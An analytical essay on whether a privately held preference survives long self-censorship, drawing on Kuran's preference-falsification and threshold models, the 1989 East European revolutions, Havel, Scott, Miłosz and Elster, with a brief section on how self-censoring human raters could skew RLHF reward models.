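# Whether a hidden true preference survives when self-censorship becomes belief

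## Self-censorship, private preferences and what there might be to recover

Self-censorship means withholding an opinion because expressing it may have bad consequences. People do it under dictatorships and at dinner parties, some for most of their lives. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether the withheld opinion survives intact, turns into the one the person has been voicing, or was never very definite. The disagreement now also matters in practice, because developers train AI systems on human judgments, and some of the people who supply those judgments may be hiding what they think.

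In a hypothetical case, a twenty-five-year-old teacher dislikes her school's policy of posting every pupil's exam rank in the corridor. Colleagues who criticize the lists lose their chance of promotion, so for twenty years she praises the lists to parents and new staff. Lately she has also been praising the lists at home to her husband, who has never repeated anything she tells him.

Her dislike may have gone, or she may still hold it and hide it even in the kitchen, out of habit or to avoid slipping at work. It may be impossible to find out which, because an investigator has only her words and conduct to go on, and she has produced both under pressure for two decades. It is also unclear whether the investigator would be recovering the opinion she held at twenty-five, the vote she would cast today, at forty-five, or a view she has not yet had the freedom to reach. Whether a preference exists,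 whether anyone can discover it, and which preference to look for are separate questions. She might have a preference that nobody can discover, and an investigator might discover something true about her that doesn't answer the original question.

The social theorist Elster (1986) distinguished two objections to methods for combining individual preferences into a collective choice. The first is that the preferences people express may be a poor guide to what they really prefer. The second is that what they really prefer may still be a fragile basis for a collective decision. The teacher's case raises the first objection, but awkwardly, because after twenty years it is unclear what "really prefer" refers to. How much her preference ought to count is a separate question, and two people could disagree about it even if they agreed entirely on what she wants.

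### Silence and pretense

The philosopher Elford points out in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?* (2026) that the term self-censorship has no settled definition. He reserves it for voluntary restraint, where the speaker has reasonable alternatives to silence, so he counts a believer who keeps quiet to avoid being burned at the stake as a victim of other people's censorship. J. P. Messina, whose view Elford discusses, defines it by motive. A self-censor fears personal consequences, while someone who merely shows restraint judges the remark out of place. Motive is the more useful test for studying what happens to a hidden opinion. The believer is far less free to speak than a dinner guest who fears embarrassment, but both have an opinion and withhold it because of what might happen to them if they voiced it.

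Preference falsification, a term coined by the economist and political scientist Timur Kuran, means publicly expressing a preference other than one's private one under social pressure. It goes further than self-censorship, which can consist of saying nothing, because the falsifier has to pretend to hold another view. The economists Morales and Samahita (2023) draw the same distinction. In one of Elford's cases, a primary school teacher rejects the sexual morality that his school wants its pupils to learn, but he doesn't challenge it because he fears for his job. He would be falsifying his preference if he told parents that he shared the school's view. In Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran gave the example of a Jew in Spain five hundred years ago who pretended to be a Christian for fear of the Inquisition. Such a person has to pray and give plausible reasons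 as well as be discreet. The invented teacher has likewise spent twenty years supplying arguments for the lists.

Both practices seem to be common, though the figures need careful reading. A post on the economics site Econlib describes confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan. Of these, 88 percent said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they truly endorsed in order to succeed socially or academically, and more than 80 percent said they had submitted classwork that misrepresented their views. The students may have partly tailored their answers to the interviewer. A more important limit here is that the interviews identify only students who believe they know their real views and admit to misrepresenting them. The invented teacher might sincerely deny pretending, and she would then be counted among the people who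 have nothing to hide.

### What Kuran's definition leaves open

Kuran calls the preference a person conveys to others her public preference. Her private preference is what she "would express in the absence of social pressures," as Econlib quotes his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

An earlier article, Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, puts the idea into a formula. He represents every possible political order as a number between 0 and 1. A person with private preference x chooses a public preference y so as to make the following sum as large as possible:

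V(y | x) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is the benefit to her reputation from being known to hold y. N is the satisfaction of integrity, which grows as y comes closer to x. Falsifying therefore reduces that satisfaction by N(1) − N(1 − |x − y|), and she does it when the gain in reputation is larger. In the teacher's case, 0 is keeping the lists and 1 is abolishing them. She starts at, say, x = 0.9 and declares y = 0 because the threat to her career outweighs the large loss of integrity.

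Without the reputation term, the sum is greatest when y equals x, so a person under no pressure states her private preference. Within the model, the teacher's praise at home therefore means either that x has moved toward 0 or that she is under some pressure there too. Her husband may have his own opinions about the lists, or she may have become her own censor. *Two Types of Self-censorship* calls the latter private self-censorship, in which a person suppresses her own attitudes although any public censor is absent or irrelevant.

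The model can't be used to choose between these explanations, because Kuran takes x, the private preference, as given from outside it. He accepts that private preferences can change, and the same article lists molding them among the tasks of a revolutionary leader. But in the formula, x does not respond to what the person has been declaring. That is a reasonable simplification for a theory of sudden revolutions, but it leaves out the possibility that someone who has declared the same thing for twenty years has come to prefer it privately.

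The definition is also counterfactual, which readers easily overlook. It concerns what a person would express in circumstances that do not exist. The New Republic's review of the book, also titled *Private Truths, Public Lies*, describes a private preference as what a person "actually wants," which is a present state of mind. The two descriptions agree only if she has a settled want that she would express once the pressure was removed. In another review with the same title, the philosopher Lomasky says the strict parallel to a public preference would be what one reveals to oneself, and guesses that Kuran found that notion opaque. He calls the counterfactual wording "somewhat defective" because people also disguise their preferences for reasons other than social pressure, such as to amuse or to seem daring. More seriously, he adds, a person's private preferences can themselves be ambiguous,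 in which case removing the pressure would not uncover one clear answer.

The definition also doesn't specify how long the pressure must be absent. In the 1989 article, Kuran equates the private preference with the position a person would take in a secret ballot. A ballot lifts the pressure for a minute or so, but the teacher would still be affected by the previous twenty years of it. If the pressure had never existed, she would have heard colleagues attack the lists and defend them, and might have sincerely come to support them or grown angrier. She would be a different person in some respects, and might vote differently. Both votes would be what she "would express in the absence of social pressures." The difference hardly matters for an opinion that someone has hidden for a week, but it may decide the answer for the teacher.

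### Three candidates for the true preference

At least three things could go by the name of the teacher's true preference. Her *earlier preference* is what she wanted before the pressure began. It is a plain fact about the past, with nothing counterfactual in it. Her *present unobserved preference* is what she would express today if she were sure that nobody was observing her, which is the secret-ballot reading of Kuran's definition. Her *later free preference* is what she would come to want after years without pressure. The same twenty years of public praise are compatible with several combinations:

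| What happened to the teacher | Earlier preference | Present unobserved preference | Later free preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hid her dislike throughout | Against the lists | Against | Against |
| She changed her mind for good | Against | For | For |
| She changed her mind, but only while the pressure lasts | Against | For | Against |
| She hid her dislike, and open debate later wins her over | Against | Against | For |

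In the last case her dislike was partly resentment at having to applaud. Once she can argue about the lists freely, she finds she does not mind them. An investigator who had accurately recovered her opinion at twenty-five would have found a view she no longer holds. People also change their minds over twenty years for ordinary reasons, so a difference between the earlier preference and the present one does not by itself show that pressure caused the change.

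The candidates require different evidence. An old diary provides evidence about the earlier preference, and an anonymous survey provides evidence about the present unobserved one. The later free preference may not be observable until the person has lived through the years in question, and even then the result could depend on whom she met and what she read.

Conduct alone reveals little about a person's private preferences. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, considers a man who joins a riot against the government. His conduct shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government and may simply think it dangerous to stand aside. Similarly, the teacher's praise shows that she would rather praise the lists than not. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes a former Nazi on whether ordinary Germans opposed Hitler. The former Nazi said that a man's answer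 depends on where, when and to whom he gives it, and that anyone who hears it still has to guess at his reasons. The guess is hard to check because different explanations can fit the same behavior exactly.

### Internalization

Internalization is the process by which a person comes to hold without pressure a view she first expressed under pressure. Elford contrasts two atheists who live among people who call atheism an evil heresy. Deborah stays an atheist and keeps quiet to avoid disapproval. Hercule comes to share the hostile view of atheism, though nobody has given him good reasons for it. Elford presents them as two people, but the teacher may have been like Deborah at twenty-five and like Hercule by forty-five, with no day on which she could have said that her view had changed.

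The social psychologist Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, looks back on a model from the 1950s that uses "internalization" more narrowly and puts another stage between it and compliance. In *compliance*, a person goes along to win a reward or avoid a punishment, and the behavior tends to appear only when the influencing party can observe it. In *identification*, she goes along because the view belongs to a relationship or role through which she defines herself. Nobody needs to be watching, but the role has to be on her mind. In *internalization*, she accepts the view because it fits her own values, and it no longer depends on its outside source.

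Kelman tested the model on Black college freshmen, who each heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as controlling rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students filled in three questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker merely brought to mind, and one with neither. The change in attitude depended on surveillance when the speaker controlled rewards, on his being in the students' thoughts when he was attractive, and on neither when he was credible. Hearing one recording is very different from spending twenty years in a school, but the experiment shows that a person can express a view when nobody is watching without holding it independently.

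If the teacher's husband poses no threat, her praise for the lists in their kitchen is hard to explain as compliance, but it may still be identification. Defending the lists could have become part of being a loyal member of staff, in which case she might sincerely vote for them today and stop caring about them a few years after she retires. Her sincerity at home therefore doesn't prove that her preference has changed permanently.

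### Human feedback and the four views

AI developers face the same problem with human feedback, meaning people's ratings or comparisons of AI outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure, which is now one part of a longer training process. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that this procedure assumes that each rater has a preference about the output and that the rating task captures it. Self-censorship could make the second assumption false. If raters mark the politically safe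 answer as better because an employer or a government might see their choices, the reward model learns their public preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that fit them for everyone who uses it. The distortion may be large, since a study by the economist Luca Braghieri, summarized in Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, found that concern for social image makes public statements up to 50 percent less informative. A developer might therefore reasonably want to correct the ratings toward what the raters would have said without pressure, but would have to decide which views to correct toward. Correcting toward what the teacher thought at twenty-five could push a model in the opposite direction from correcting toward what she would say in private today.

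Whether there is a true preference to find depends on which of four views is right. On the *persistence view*, the original preference survives behind the concealment, so the teacher still dislikes the lists. Kuran's *Now out of Never* explains the East European revolutions of 1989 this way. On the *change view*, long concealment alters the preference itself, so her praise at home may by now be honest. On the *construction view*, she never had a single definite preference about the lists, because people form preferences when they express them or attribute them to one another. On the *idealization view*, her true preference is what she would want under specified better conditions, such as fuller information and freedom from fear, even if she has never wanted it.

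## The view that the original preference survives

The best-known argument for the persistence view comes from the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989. Governments that had looked secure for decades lost power, several within weeks, and the crowds in the streets included people who had marched and voted for those governments when told to. Kuran argued in *Now out of Never* (1991) that most of these people already disliked their governments before the protests but hid it while opposition looked dangerous and hopeless, and that they stopped hiding it once enough others had.

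The surprise at the Communist Party's collapse in Czechoslovakia is part of the evidence for this view. Saxonberg (1999), in *The ‘Velvet Revolution’ and the Limits of Rational Choice Models*, drew on interviews with Czechoslovak student leaders and with activists of Civic Forum, the opposition movement formed during the revolution. Most of the student organizers had expected reform-minded communists to take over and keep the one-party state, and the Civic Forum activists told him that the party's collapse surprised them. A demonstration of about 10,000 people in Prague in 1988 had led to nothing, yet a rally only a few thousand larger, fifteen months later, led to the fall of the old order. Widespread but hidden dislike of the regime would explain both the crowds and the surprise. If the dislike had been visible to everyone, somebody should have predicted the collapse, and if there had been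 little of it, the crowds would be hard to explain.

### Kuran's ten people

Kuran's account rests on the same trade-off between integrity and reputation as his 1989 formula. Speaking out harms a person's reputation less as more people do it, and a person's threshold is the size of visible opposition at which that harm becomes smaller than the loss of integrity from hiding their preference.

Kuran illustrates this with a society of ten people, whose thresholds, as percentages of the population, are:

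0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

Person 1 opposes the government openly whatever anyone else does, and person 10 always supports it. With only person 1 in opposition, visible opposition stands at 10 percent. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so nothing happens, possibly for years. Then person 2 has an unpleasant encounter at a government ministry, and her threshold drops from 20 to 10:

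0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The existing 10 percent is now enough for her to join the opposition, which raises it to 20 percent. That is enough for person 3, who raises it to 30 percent, and then person 4 joins. This continues until person 9, with a threshold of 80, joins the eight people already in opposition, and the total settles at 90 percent. By then eight people have changed sides in public, although only the first of them has changed her mind.

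Kuran then changes only person 3's threshold, from 20 to 30. Person 2 still joins, but the opposition stops at 20 percent. Before the incident at the ministry, the two societies would have looked the same, with one dissident and nine loyal citizens. Kuran and Romero (2019) argue more generally in *The Logic of Revolutions* that revolutions are hard to foresee because nobody can observe some of the main things that decide whether a person joins a protest.

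In 1989 many thresholds fell at about the same time. According to Gimelstein's 2013 summary of Kuran's article, the causes included the open complaints that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost allowed, successful protests in neighboring countries, and small concessions that encouraged people to demand larger ones. Each revolution took less time than the one before.

The example shows what would happen if hidden dislike lasted, but not why it would last, since Kuran again takes private preferences as given. The persistence view must also explain how someone can applaud a government for decades and still dislike it.

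### What keeps a hidden opinion alive

Václav Havel, the Czech playwright who became president after the revolution, described this kind of pretense eleven years before it ended. In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), he imagines a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window, among the onions and carrots. The greengrocer has no interest in the slogan and displays it because refusing would bring trouble. Havel points out that the greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign stating plainly that he was afraid and therefore obedient, although that is what he tells the authorities by displaying the slogan.

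One day the greengrocer stops voting in sham elections and starts saying what he thinks at political meetings. Havel writes that he "discovers once more his suppressed identity and dignity." His superiors then move him to the warehouse and cut his pay, and his children may lose their chance of higher education. In Havel's telling, the greengrocer can still revolt after years of obedience because the discomfort of lying has kept part of him from going along with the pretense.

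That supports the persistence view only in part. The greengrocer is an invented figure, and he recovers the ability to speak for himself, which is less specific than an opinion. Havel doesn't suggest that the greengrocer already had a settled view about the workers of the world. The slogan's lofty wording also spares him some of the shame by letting him avoid admitting to himself why he obeys. Less discomfort may make a pretense easier to live with for decades, but it also does less to preserve the old view.

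The political scientist James Scott's argument relies more on the company of fellow subordinates than on individual conscience. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) he distinguished what subordinates say in front of the powerful (the public transcript) from what they say among themselves (the hidden transcript). One of his cases is Aggy, an enslaved cook whose master beat her daughter in front of her. She stayed as deferential as usual until he left, then described to the family's governess, in vivid biblical detail, a coming day of vengeance on the whites. Scott doubts that anyone could improvise such a speech. He thinks Aggy was drawing on a version of Christianity that enslaved people had worked out together, out of their masters' hearing.

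Scott argues that a hidden opinion survives because people keep expressing it to each other. To do this they need places where the powerful can't hear them and companions who won't inform on them. They also express some of it in public, disguised in gossip, songs, folktales and jokes. In a Soviet joke that Ronald Reagan liked to tell, a man pays for a car and learns that he can collect it in ten years. He asks whether to come in the morning or the afternoon, because the plumber is coming that morning. The joke works only if the listener already knows what is wrong with the economy, so when someone laughs, the teller is reassured that they have noticed too.

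Kuran reports that in Iran before the 1979 revolution, some high-level bureaucrats similarly criticized the Shah's lavish celebration of 2,500 years of monarchy, but only among family and close friends. Small circles like these help explain how dislike can last while staying hidden. People can keep voicing an opinion to a few trusted friends without learning how many strangers share it.

Scott also allowed for exceptions. He thought subordinates might really come to accept their position if many of them could expect to rise to power themselves, or if their rulers isolated and watched them so closely that they had nowhere to talk freely. The teacher from the first section comes close to meeting both conditions. She hopes for promotion, and she may express only praise, even at home. If Scott is right about what preserves a hidden view, such a view is more likely to survive in someone who complains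 to friends every week than in someone who has hidden her opinion from everyone.

### Dislike and fear in one number

A crowd that appears suddenly shows that the visible opposition reached many people's thresholds for joining, but not how much each threshold depended on dislike and how much on fear.

A simplified version of Kuran's 1989 formula makes the difficulty exact. As before, x is the private preference and y the public one, with 0 now standing for the government and 1 for the opposition. Suppose the integrity a person keeps is simply 1 − |x − y|. Siding with the opposition (y = 1) then leaves her with x, and siding with the government (y = 0) leaves her with 1 − x, so opposition gains her 2x − 1 in integrity. Suppose also that the penalty for joining the opposition is c(1 − 2S), where S is the share of people already in it and c is how much she has at stake in her job, safety and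 friendships. The penalty shrinks as the opposition grows and turns into a reward once more than half the population has joined. She joins when:

2x − 1 ≥ c(1 − 2S)

| Person | Private preference x | Stakes c | Joins when the opposition reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponent with a lot to lose | 0.9 | 2 | 30 percent |
| Mild opponent with less to lose | 0.7 | 1 | 30 percent |
| Mild supporter of the government | 0.3 | 1 | 70 percent |

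The two opponents join at the same moment, although one dislikes the government much more than the other. The supporter joins later, because by then staying loyal is worse for them than pretending to oppose the government. An observer who knew only when each of them joined couldn't work out what any of them wanted. In his 1989 article, Kuran avoids this problem by assuming that everyone values reputation and integrity in the same way, so that thresholds differ only because private preferences do. The assumption is convenient for studying how a revolution spreads, but it can't be used to infer real people's preferences from the order in which they joined.

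A classroom game shows how a fall in fear alone can produce the whole cascade. In the Center for History and New Media's *Simulating the Velvet Revolution*, written by Kevin Deegan-Krause of Wayne State University, each student gets a playing card whose number is how many others must be dissenting before that student will. Students dissent by holding up their cards. The student with the ace goes first, but nobody follows because the next-lowest card is a two. The class then hears that the government has become less likely to retaliate, which lowers everyone's threshold by one. The student with the two now joins, then the one with the three, and soon the whole class is dissenting, including the students with nines and tens, who were relatively fond of the old regime. This cascade would look the same from outside as the one in Kuran's example, which starts with one woman's growing dislike rather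 than a general fall in fear.

The difference matters a great deal to the persistence view. If people come out against the government because doing so has become safer, many of them probably disliked it already. If they come out because they recently turned against the government, their dislike is new. If they come out because they now fear the opposition, they may not dislike the government at all.

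Kuran himself gives fear a large role. He traces the French and Iranian revolutions largely to a loosening of repression. The Shah, for example, gave the press more freedom and allowed civilians open trials before military tribunals, partly to forestall American pressure over human rights. In the 1989 model, a rise in private discontent can help prepare a revolution but can't start one by itself. Kuran also cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960, which found that the level of collective violence did not follow the level of mass discontent. This finding helps the persistence view by showing that discontent can exist without revolt. It also means the size of a revolt is a poor measure of discontent.

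Saxonberg thinks the threshold explanation risks being circular, because its defenders can infer whether thresholds fell far enough from whether the revolution succeeded, which is what the thresholds are supposed to explain. They also take the underlying preferences for granted. His interviews also point to a motive other than dislike or fear, since many people simply enjoyed demonstrating. For many it was their first chance to express an opinion in a political event that the state had not organized. According to the student leaders, the less committed students came to the early meetings, perhaps went to a few demonstrations, and then treated the strike as an extended vacation and went back to the mountains. These are a few organizers' recollections several years later, but they make it harder to assume that everyone in the square was finally expressing a long-suppressed opinion.

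Historians also disagree about how much the crowds mattered. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Poles and Catholics like to stress the Polish pope's visits, while Germans and Hungarians credit the Hungarian reform communists who opened the border. The historian Stephen Kotkin describes 1989 as mainly an implosion of the communist establishment. If officials had already lost the will to defend the system, the size of the crowds may reflect how safe the streets had become as much as how many people had been hiding their views.

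### People who say they were always opposed

Asking people who joined a successful revolution what they used to believe is unreliable, because its success makes past dissent respectable and past loyalty dangerous, which gives them a new reason to misrepresent themselves. Kuran predicts that many will backdate their loss of faith in the old order and exaggerate the risks they took against it. He warns that observers will therefore overestimate how much hidden opposition there was.

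This difficulty affects some of Kuran's own evidence. Four years before the Iranian revolution, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join the Shah's new Resurgence Party. Kuran infers from accounts given after the revolution that many of them privately resented it. He adds in a note that people who served a fallen regime have a strong incentive to say they did so only to avoid reprisals. Some surely did resent it, but the later accounts can't show how many.

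Revolutionary governments seem to have understood this problem, and Kuran uses it to explain why they so often turn on people who marched for them. The new rulers of Iran had good reason to suspect that the crowds against the Shah included many who didn't want an Islamic state, and some who had done well under the monarchy. They executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had joined the demonstrations while it was still dangerous. Taking that risk was better evidence of sincere opposition to the Shah than most people had, but it didn't protect them because it didn't prove that they wanted an Islamic state.

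People also revise their political pasts under much milder conditions. Kuran notes that after ordinary elections, more people claim to have voted for the winner than actually did. Sunstein reports that in several recent conversations, people told him "I never liked that DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion programs) and said they couldn't admit it until now. Such a person may have hidden her dislike for years, may have changed her mind as public opinion shifted, or may still support the programs and be hiding that.

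### What the collapse can prove

Defenders of the persistence view can reply with records made before the collapse. Kuran praises Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution for using such records. Tocqueville worked almost entirely from documents older than the revolution, such as minutes of assemblies, instructions to deputies and confidential government files, and he checked later accounts against them. He found that French people of all backgrounds had tried to hide what they used to think. For Eastern Europe, the equivalents include diaries, underground publications and confidential surveys. Havel's essay is another, and because he wrote it in 1978, he can't have been adjusting his story to fit the outcome. But he was a dissident and could only guess what actual greengrocers thought.

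The speed of the collapse gives them another argument. Hundreds of thousands of people are unlikely to acquire a serious grievance against their whole political system within two weeks. Whatever brought the crowds out in November 1989, much of their dislike must already have existed in October. This is a good argument that the dislike was months old, but much weaker evidence that it was decades old. Kuran's theory concerns people who "come to dislike their government," and he mentions economic decline and television as possible causes. Someone who sincerely believed in communism in 1950, lost that belief in 1980 and hid the loss until 1989 would fit his theory. Her hidden preference in 1989 would be opposition, but her earlier preference was the support for communism she had displayed all along.

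How much a person's conduct reveals also depends on when she joined the opposition. Person 2 in Kuran's example came out when only one other person had, so she probably disliked the government a good deal. Person 9 came out when eight of the ten were already in opposition, and by then staying home may have been riskier. The people who hid longest joined last, when joining reveals least. They may be the most frightened opponents or the least opposed. The events of 1989 are therefore good evidence that dislike can survive in hiding, but weak evidence that it did in any particular person who waited until the end. If the teacher were the second person in a staff meeting to speak against the exam lists, her colleagues could reasonably conclude that she had disliked the lists for some time, but they would learn very little about what she had been thinking for twenty years if she raised her hand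 after most of the room had.

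## The view that concealment changes the preference

Although Kuran's threshold model treats private preferences as fixed, he argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* that long pretense can change them. If he is right, the teacher may no longer be hiding anything. She might have lost the reasons for her dislike, come to hold the view she was pretending to hold, or stopped wanting something she couldn't have. Some of these changes would be much easier to undo than others.

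### Losing the reasons

People get many of the reasons for their opinions from others, and self-censorship reduces the number of reasons they hear. According to *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's argument on the teaching site Living Economics, when a policy has public favor, people hear less and less about its disadvantages. They become more conscious of its advantages, and in the long run private opinion also moves in its favor. Ideas that were "unthinkable," in the sense that anyone who entertained them seemed uncivil or immoral, may eventually become "unthought." Someone who has never heard that women should have the same education as men, or that caste violates equality, may never think of either idea.

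The process works most completely on people who arrive later. Suppose the first critics of the exam lists argued that pupils near the bottom give up. If a tenth of the staff leaves each year, regardless of length of service, only about 12 percent of those who heard that argument will still be at the school twenty years later. The people who replaced those who left arrived when it was already unwise to repeat the argument. They may support the lists sincerely, with no earlier dislike for an investigator to recover. The teacher helped cause this, as she was among those who praised the lists to new staff.

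The argument is weaker for the teacher herself. She did hear the objection, and she walks past the lists every working day, so she may see the evidence for it again. She could also forget why she disliked the lists and still dislike them, although she would then find it harder to answer a colleague who defended them. Scott's hidden transcript also weakens the argument, because people who complain to each other in private keep sharing their reasons.

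Governments can also find it hard to remove the reasons behind an unwelcome opinion. The poet Czesław Miłosz, who defected from communist Poland in 1951, gave an example in his essay *Murti-Bing* (Partisan Review, 1951). The greatest Polish poets disliked Russia, but the state had to keep publishing some of their poems and teaching them in schools because they were Polish classics. Children could therefore learn that dislike from government textbooks.

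### Ketman and the pill of Murti-Bing

Miłosz was more interested in adults who already had their own opinions. *The Captive Mind* (Miłosz, 1953), which grew out of the essay, describes how writers and other intellectuals came to serve the new communist government. He thought they did so in two ways, which he called Ketman and the pill of Murti-Bing.

Ketman is deliberate pretense. Miłosz took the word from Arthur de Gobineau, a nineteenth-century French writer who described how Muslims in Persia hid their beliefs from people they thought were in error. *Double Identity in Czesław Miłosz's The Captive Mind* (Rechlewicz, 2022) explains that it has many varieties. In national Ketman, a man loudly admires the Soviet Union and privately despises the Russians as barbarians. In professional Ketman, a scientist delivers conference papers that follow the party line so that he can use his own methods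 in the laboratory. Such people know what they think and know they are hiding it, as the persistence view predicts.

The pill stands for conversion. It comes from *Insatiability*, a novel by Stanisław Ignacy Witkiewicz in which an Eastern army threatens Poland and hawkers sell pills containing the philosophy of a Mongolian thinker named Murti-Bing. In Miłosz's retelling in the Partisan Review essay, a man who takes them becomes serene. The problems that used to torment him seem superficial, and he no longer regards the approaching army as a tragedy. Jissov (2021), in *A Wretched Subjectivity*, describes the novel slightly differently, saying that the drug makes people receptive to a religion that then erases their individual personalities.

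Miłosz thought that Stalinist doctrine had a similar effect on many intellectuals, and that fear was only part of the explanation. They also longed for harmony and worried that anything they wrote outside the doctrine would be worthless. Miłosz writes that such a man "ceases to think and write otherwise than as necessary." He has no contemplative poems hidden in his desk drawer, because he has lost the impulse to write them. If Miłosz is right, a search of the man's private papers would find no hidden preference because he no longer has one.

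Ketman can also turn into something closer to conversion. Miłosz remarks that an actor who plays a part long enough grows into it until he can't tell his true self from the one he simulates, and that even close friends end up speaking to each other in Party slogans. Rechlewicz adds that this fusion with the role reduces the tension of constant camouflage. The teacher's praise in her own kitchen could have started this way. She would have begun watching her words at home for safety and continued because it was less tiring than switching roles every evening.

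But Miłosz's remark concerns what the actor can tell about himself. A man who can't distinguish his own opinion from his performance may have lost the opinion, or he may still have it and no longer recognize it. Miłosz thought that even converts kept part of their former selves. In the novel, composers who used to write dissonant music turn to marches and odes after the conquest, but they can't shed their former personalities and go mad. In the Partisan Review essay, he writes that in real converts "the old moral and aesthetic standards continue to exist on some deep inner plane." He expected complete conversion only from a generation raised in the new society, and he doubted that it would come soon, since even young people in the Soviet Union insisted on reading Dostoevsky. His evidence therefore supports the change view less firmly than the image of the pill suggests.

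Concealment can also change a preference without bringing it closer to the official one. According to Rechlewicz, whatever a person protects through Ketman takes on a special value. Miłosz's example is a painter who tries to smuggle the beauty of the world into a picture of a collective farm. He would be lost if he had complete freedom, because beauty matters more to him the less of it he may paint. The teacher's dislike of the lists could be like this if it has survived mainly as her one private act of defiance. She would still report it in an anonymous survey, but it might fade once she was free to express it openly.

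Some of Miłosz's contemporaries thought he was dignifying plain opportunism. The writers Zbigniew Herbert and Gustaw Herling-Grudziński, a former prisoner in the Soviet gulag, held that Stalinism in Poland relied on violence and that the new faith had no compelling power. Many other intellectuals remembered real conviction, and the historian of ideas Andrzej Walicki said that he had practiced Ketman himself. Rechlewicz thinks that one person can accept parts of the doctrine while pretending to accept the rest. These memories are hard to weigh against each other because former supporters of the regime may find it easier to admit to a mistaken belief than to cowardice, and people who refused to join may be too quick to see cowardice in those who did.

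### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster analyzed a way that preferences can change without censorship or playing a part. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. A person's wants adjust, without her noticing, to what she can get, which spares her the frustration of wanting what she can't have. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content and from learning, in which a person changes her mind because she has found out more about the alternatives.

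Adaptation and learning can produce the same preference, but Elster expected that an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options do. A preference learned from experience should last, because the person still knows what she found out. Suppose the teacher stopped minding the lists because nobody at the school had any hope of abolishing them. If a new head announces a staff vote, her dislike should return. If she stopped minding because she saw weaker pupils start to work harder, she should vote to keep the lists. She would have given the same sincere answer in both cases the day before the announcement, even though her later free preference differs.

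Self-censorship makes this test less reliable. The teacher has spent twenty years in a school where people mention only the benefits of the lists, so what she takes for learning may rest on only half of the evidence. Her support could easily outlast the pressure but end when someone showed her the evidence against the lists. A quick reversal would not prove that she had adapted either, since someone who had been hiding her dislike would vote the same way.

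Elster was also writing about what people can have, not what they can safely say. If the teacher thinks abolition is possible and keeps quiet only to protect her career, the fable doesn't fit her. It fits better if the silence makes abolition look hopeless. When all her colleagues hide their dislike of the lists, each will think the lists are there to stay and have a reason to stop minding them, even if together they would win a vote to abolish them.

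### A model of preferences that follow behavior

Kuran and Sandholm (2008), in *Cultural Integration and Its Discontents*, turned this kind of drift into equations. Their subject was how neighboring cultures blend, but they point out that the mechanism resembles one in Kuran's 1995 book. People meet in random pairs, and each of them gains both from acting like the other person and from acting as she privately prefers. With x for a person's private preference and y for what she does in public, as in Kuran's 1989 formula, her payoff is:

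payoff = −w(y − y′)² − (y − x)²

Here y′ is the other person's action and w is the weight she puts on coordinating. Because she can't adjust to every partner separately, she chooses one compromise for all of them. If m is the average private preference in the group, that compromise is:

y = (w·m + x) / (w + 1)

The greater the weight on coordination, the closer her behavior is to the group's average preference. Unlike in the 1989 formula, the private preference then moves toward the behavior, and moves faster when the gap is wider:

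rate of change of x = y − x

Together the two equations give her private preference at any time t, where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718:

x(t) = m + (x(0) − m) · e^(−wt/(w+1))

As before, let 0 mean keeping the exam lists and 1 mean abolishing them. The teacher starts at 0.9 among colleagues who average 0.2, and she puts three times as much weight on coordination as on her own preference, so w = 3. The units of time are arbitrary.

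| Time | Private preference x | Public behavior y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

At first she conceals a good deal, but by the end she conceals almost nothing because her preference barely differs from what she expresses. In the long run, everyone in the group converges on the group's initial average. A larger w brings them there sooner but doesn't change where they end up.

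This result is less general than it looks, because the only pressure in the model comes from other people's behavior. The group's average behavior therefore always equals its average private preference, so the model can't produce a school where most of the staff dislike the lists but nearly all praise them, which is the situation Kuran described in Eastern Europe. The model can produce one if the head also penalizes any departure from the official line, which adds a term −v·y² to each person's payoff. Average behavior then falls to m/(1 + v). If the staff average 0.8 in private and v is 3, they behave on average as if they wanted 0.2. If the pressure is steady and preferences still move toward behavior, both keep falling until everyone sincerely wants the lists, including the majority who had privately disliked them.

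Kuran and Sandholm also consider two communities that meet in a city center and return to separate neighborhoods. The neighborhoods resemble Scott's private meeting places, but in the model they only slow the change. As long as the groups keep meeting and their membership stays fixed, both converge on a single preference, which depends on their sizes and on how hard each tries to fit in with the other. If 900 people whose preferences average 0.2 meet 100 whose preferences average 0.9, and both groups try equally hard to fit in, everyone ends up at 0.27. If the smaller group puts three times as much weight on fitting in as the larger one does, everyone ends up at about 0.23.

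The communities stay distinct only if newcomers keep arriving with the original preferences, as immigrants may. Even then, the older members drift toward a mixture of the two cultures. An outsider would see that the minority opinion had survived and might conclude that its original holders had kept it, when newcomers had replaced them.

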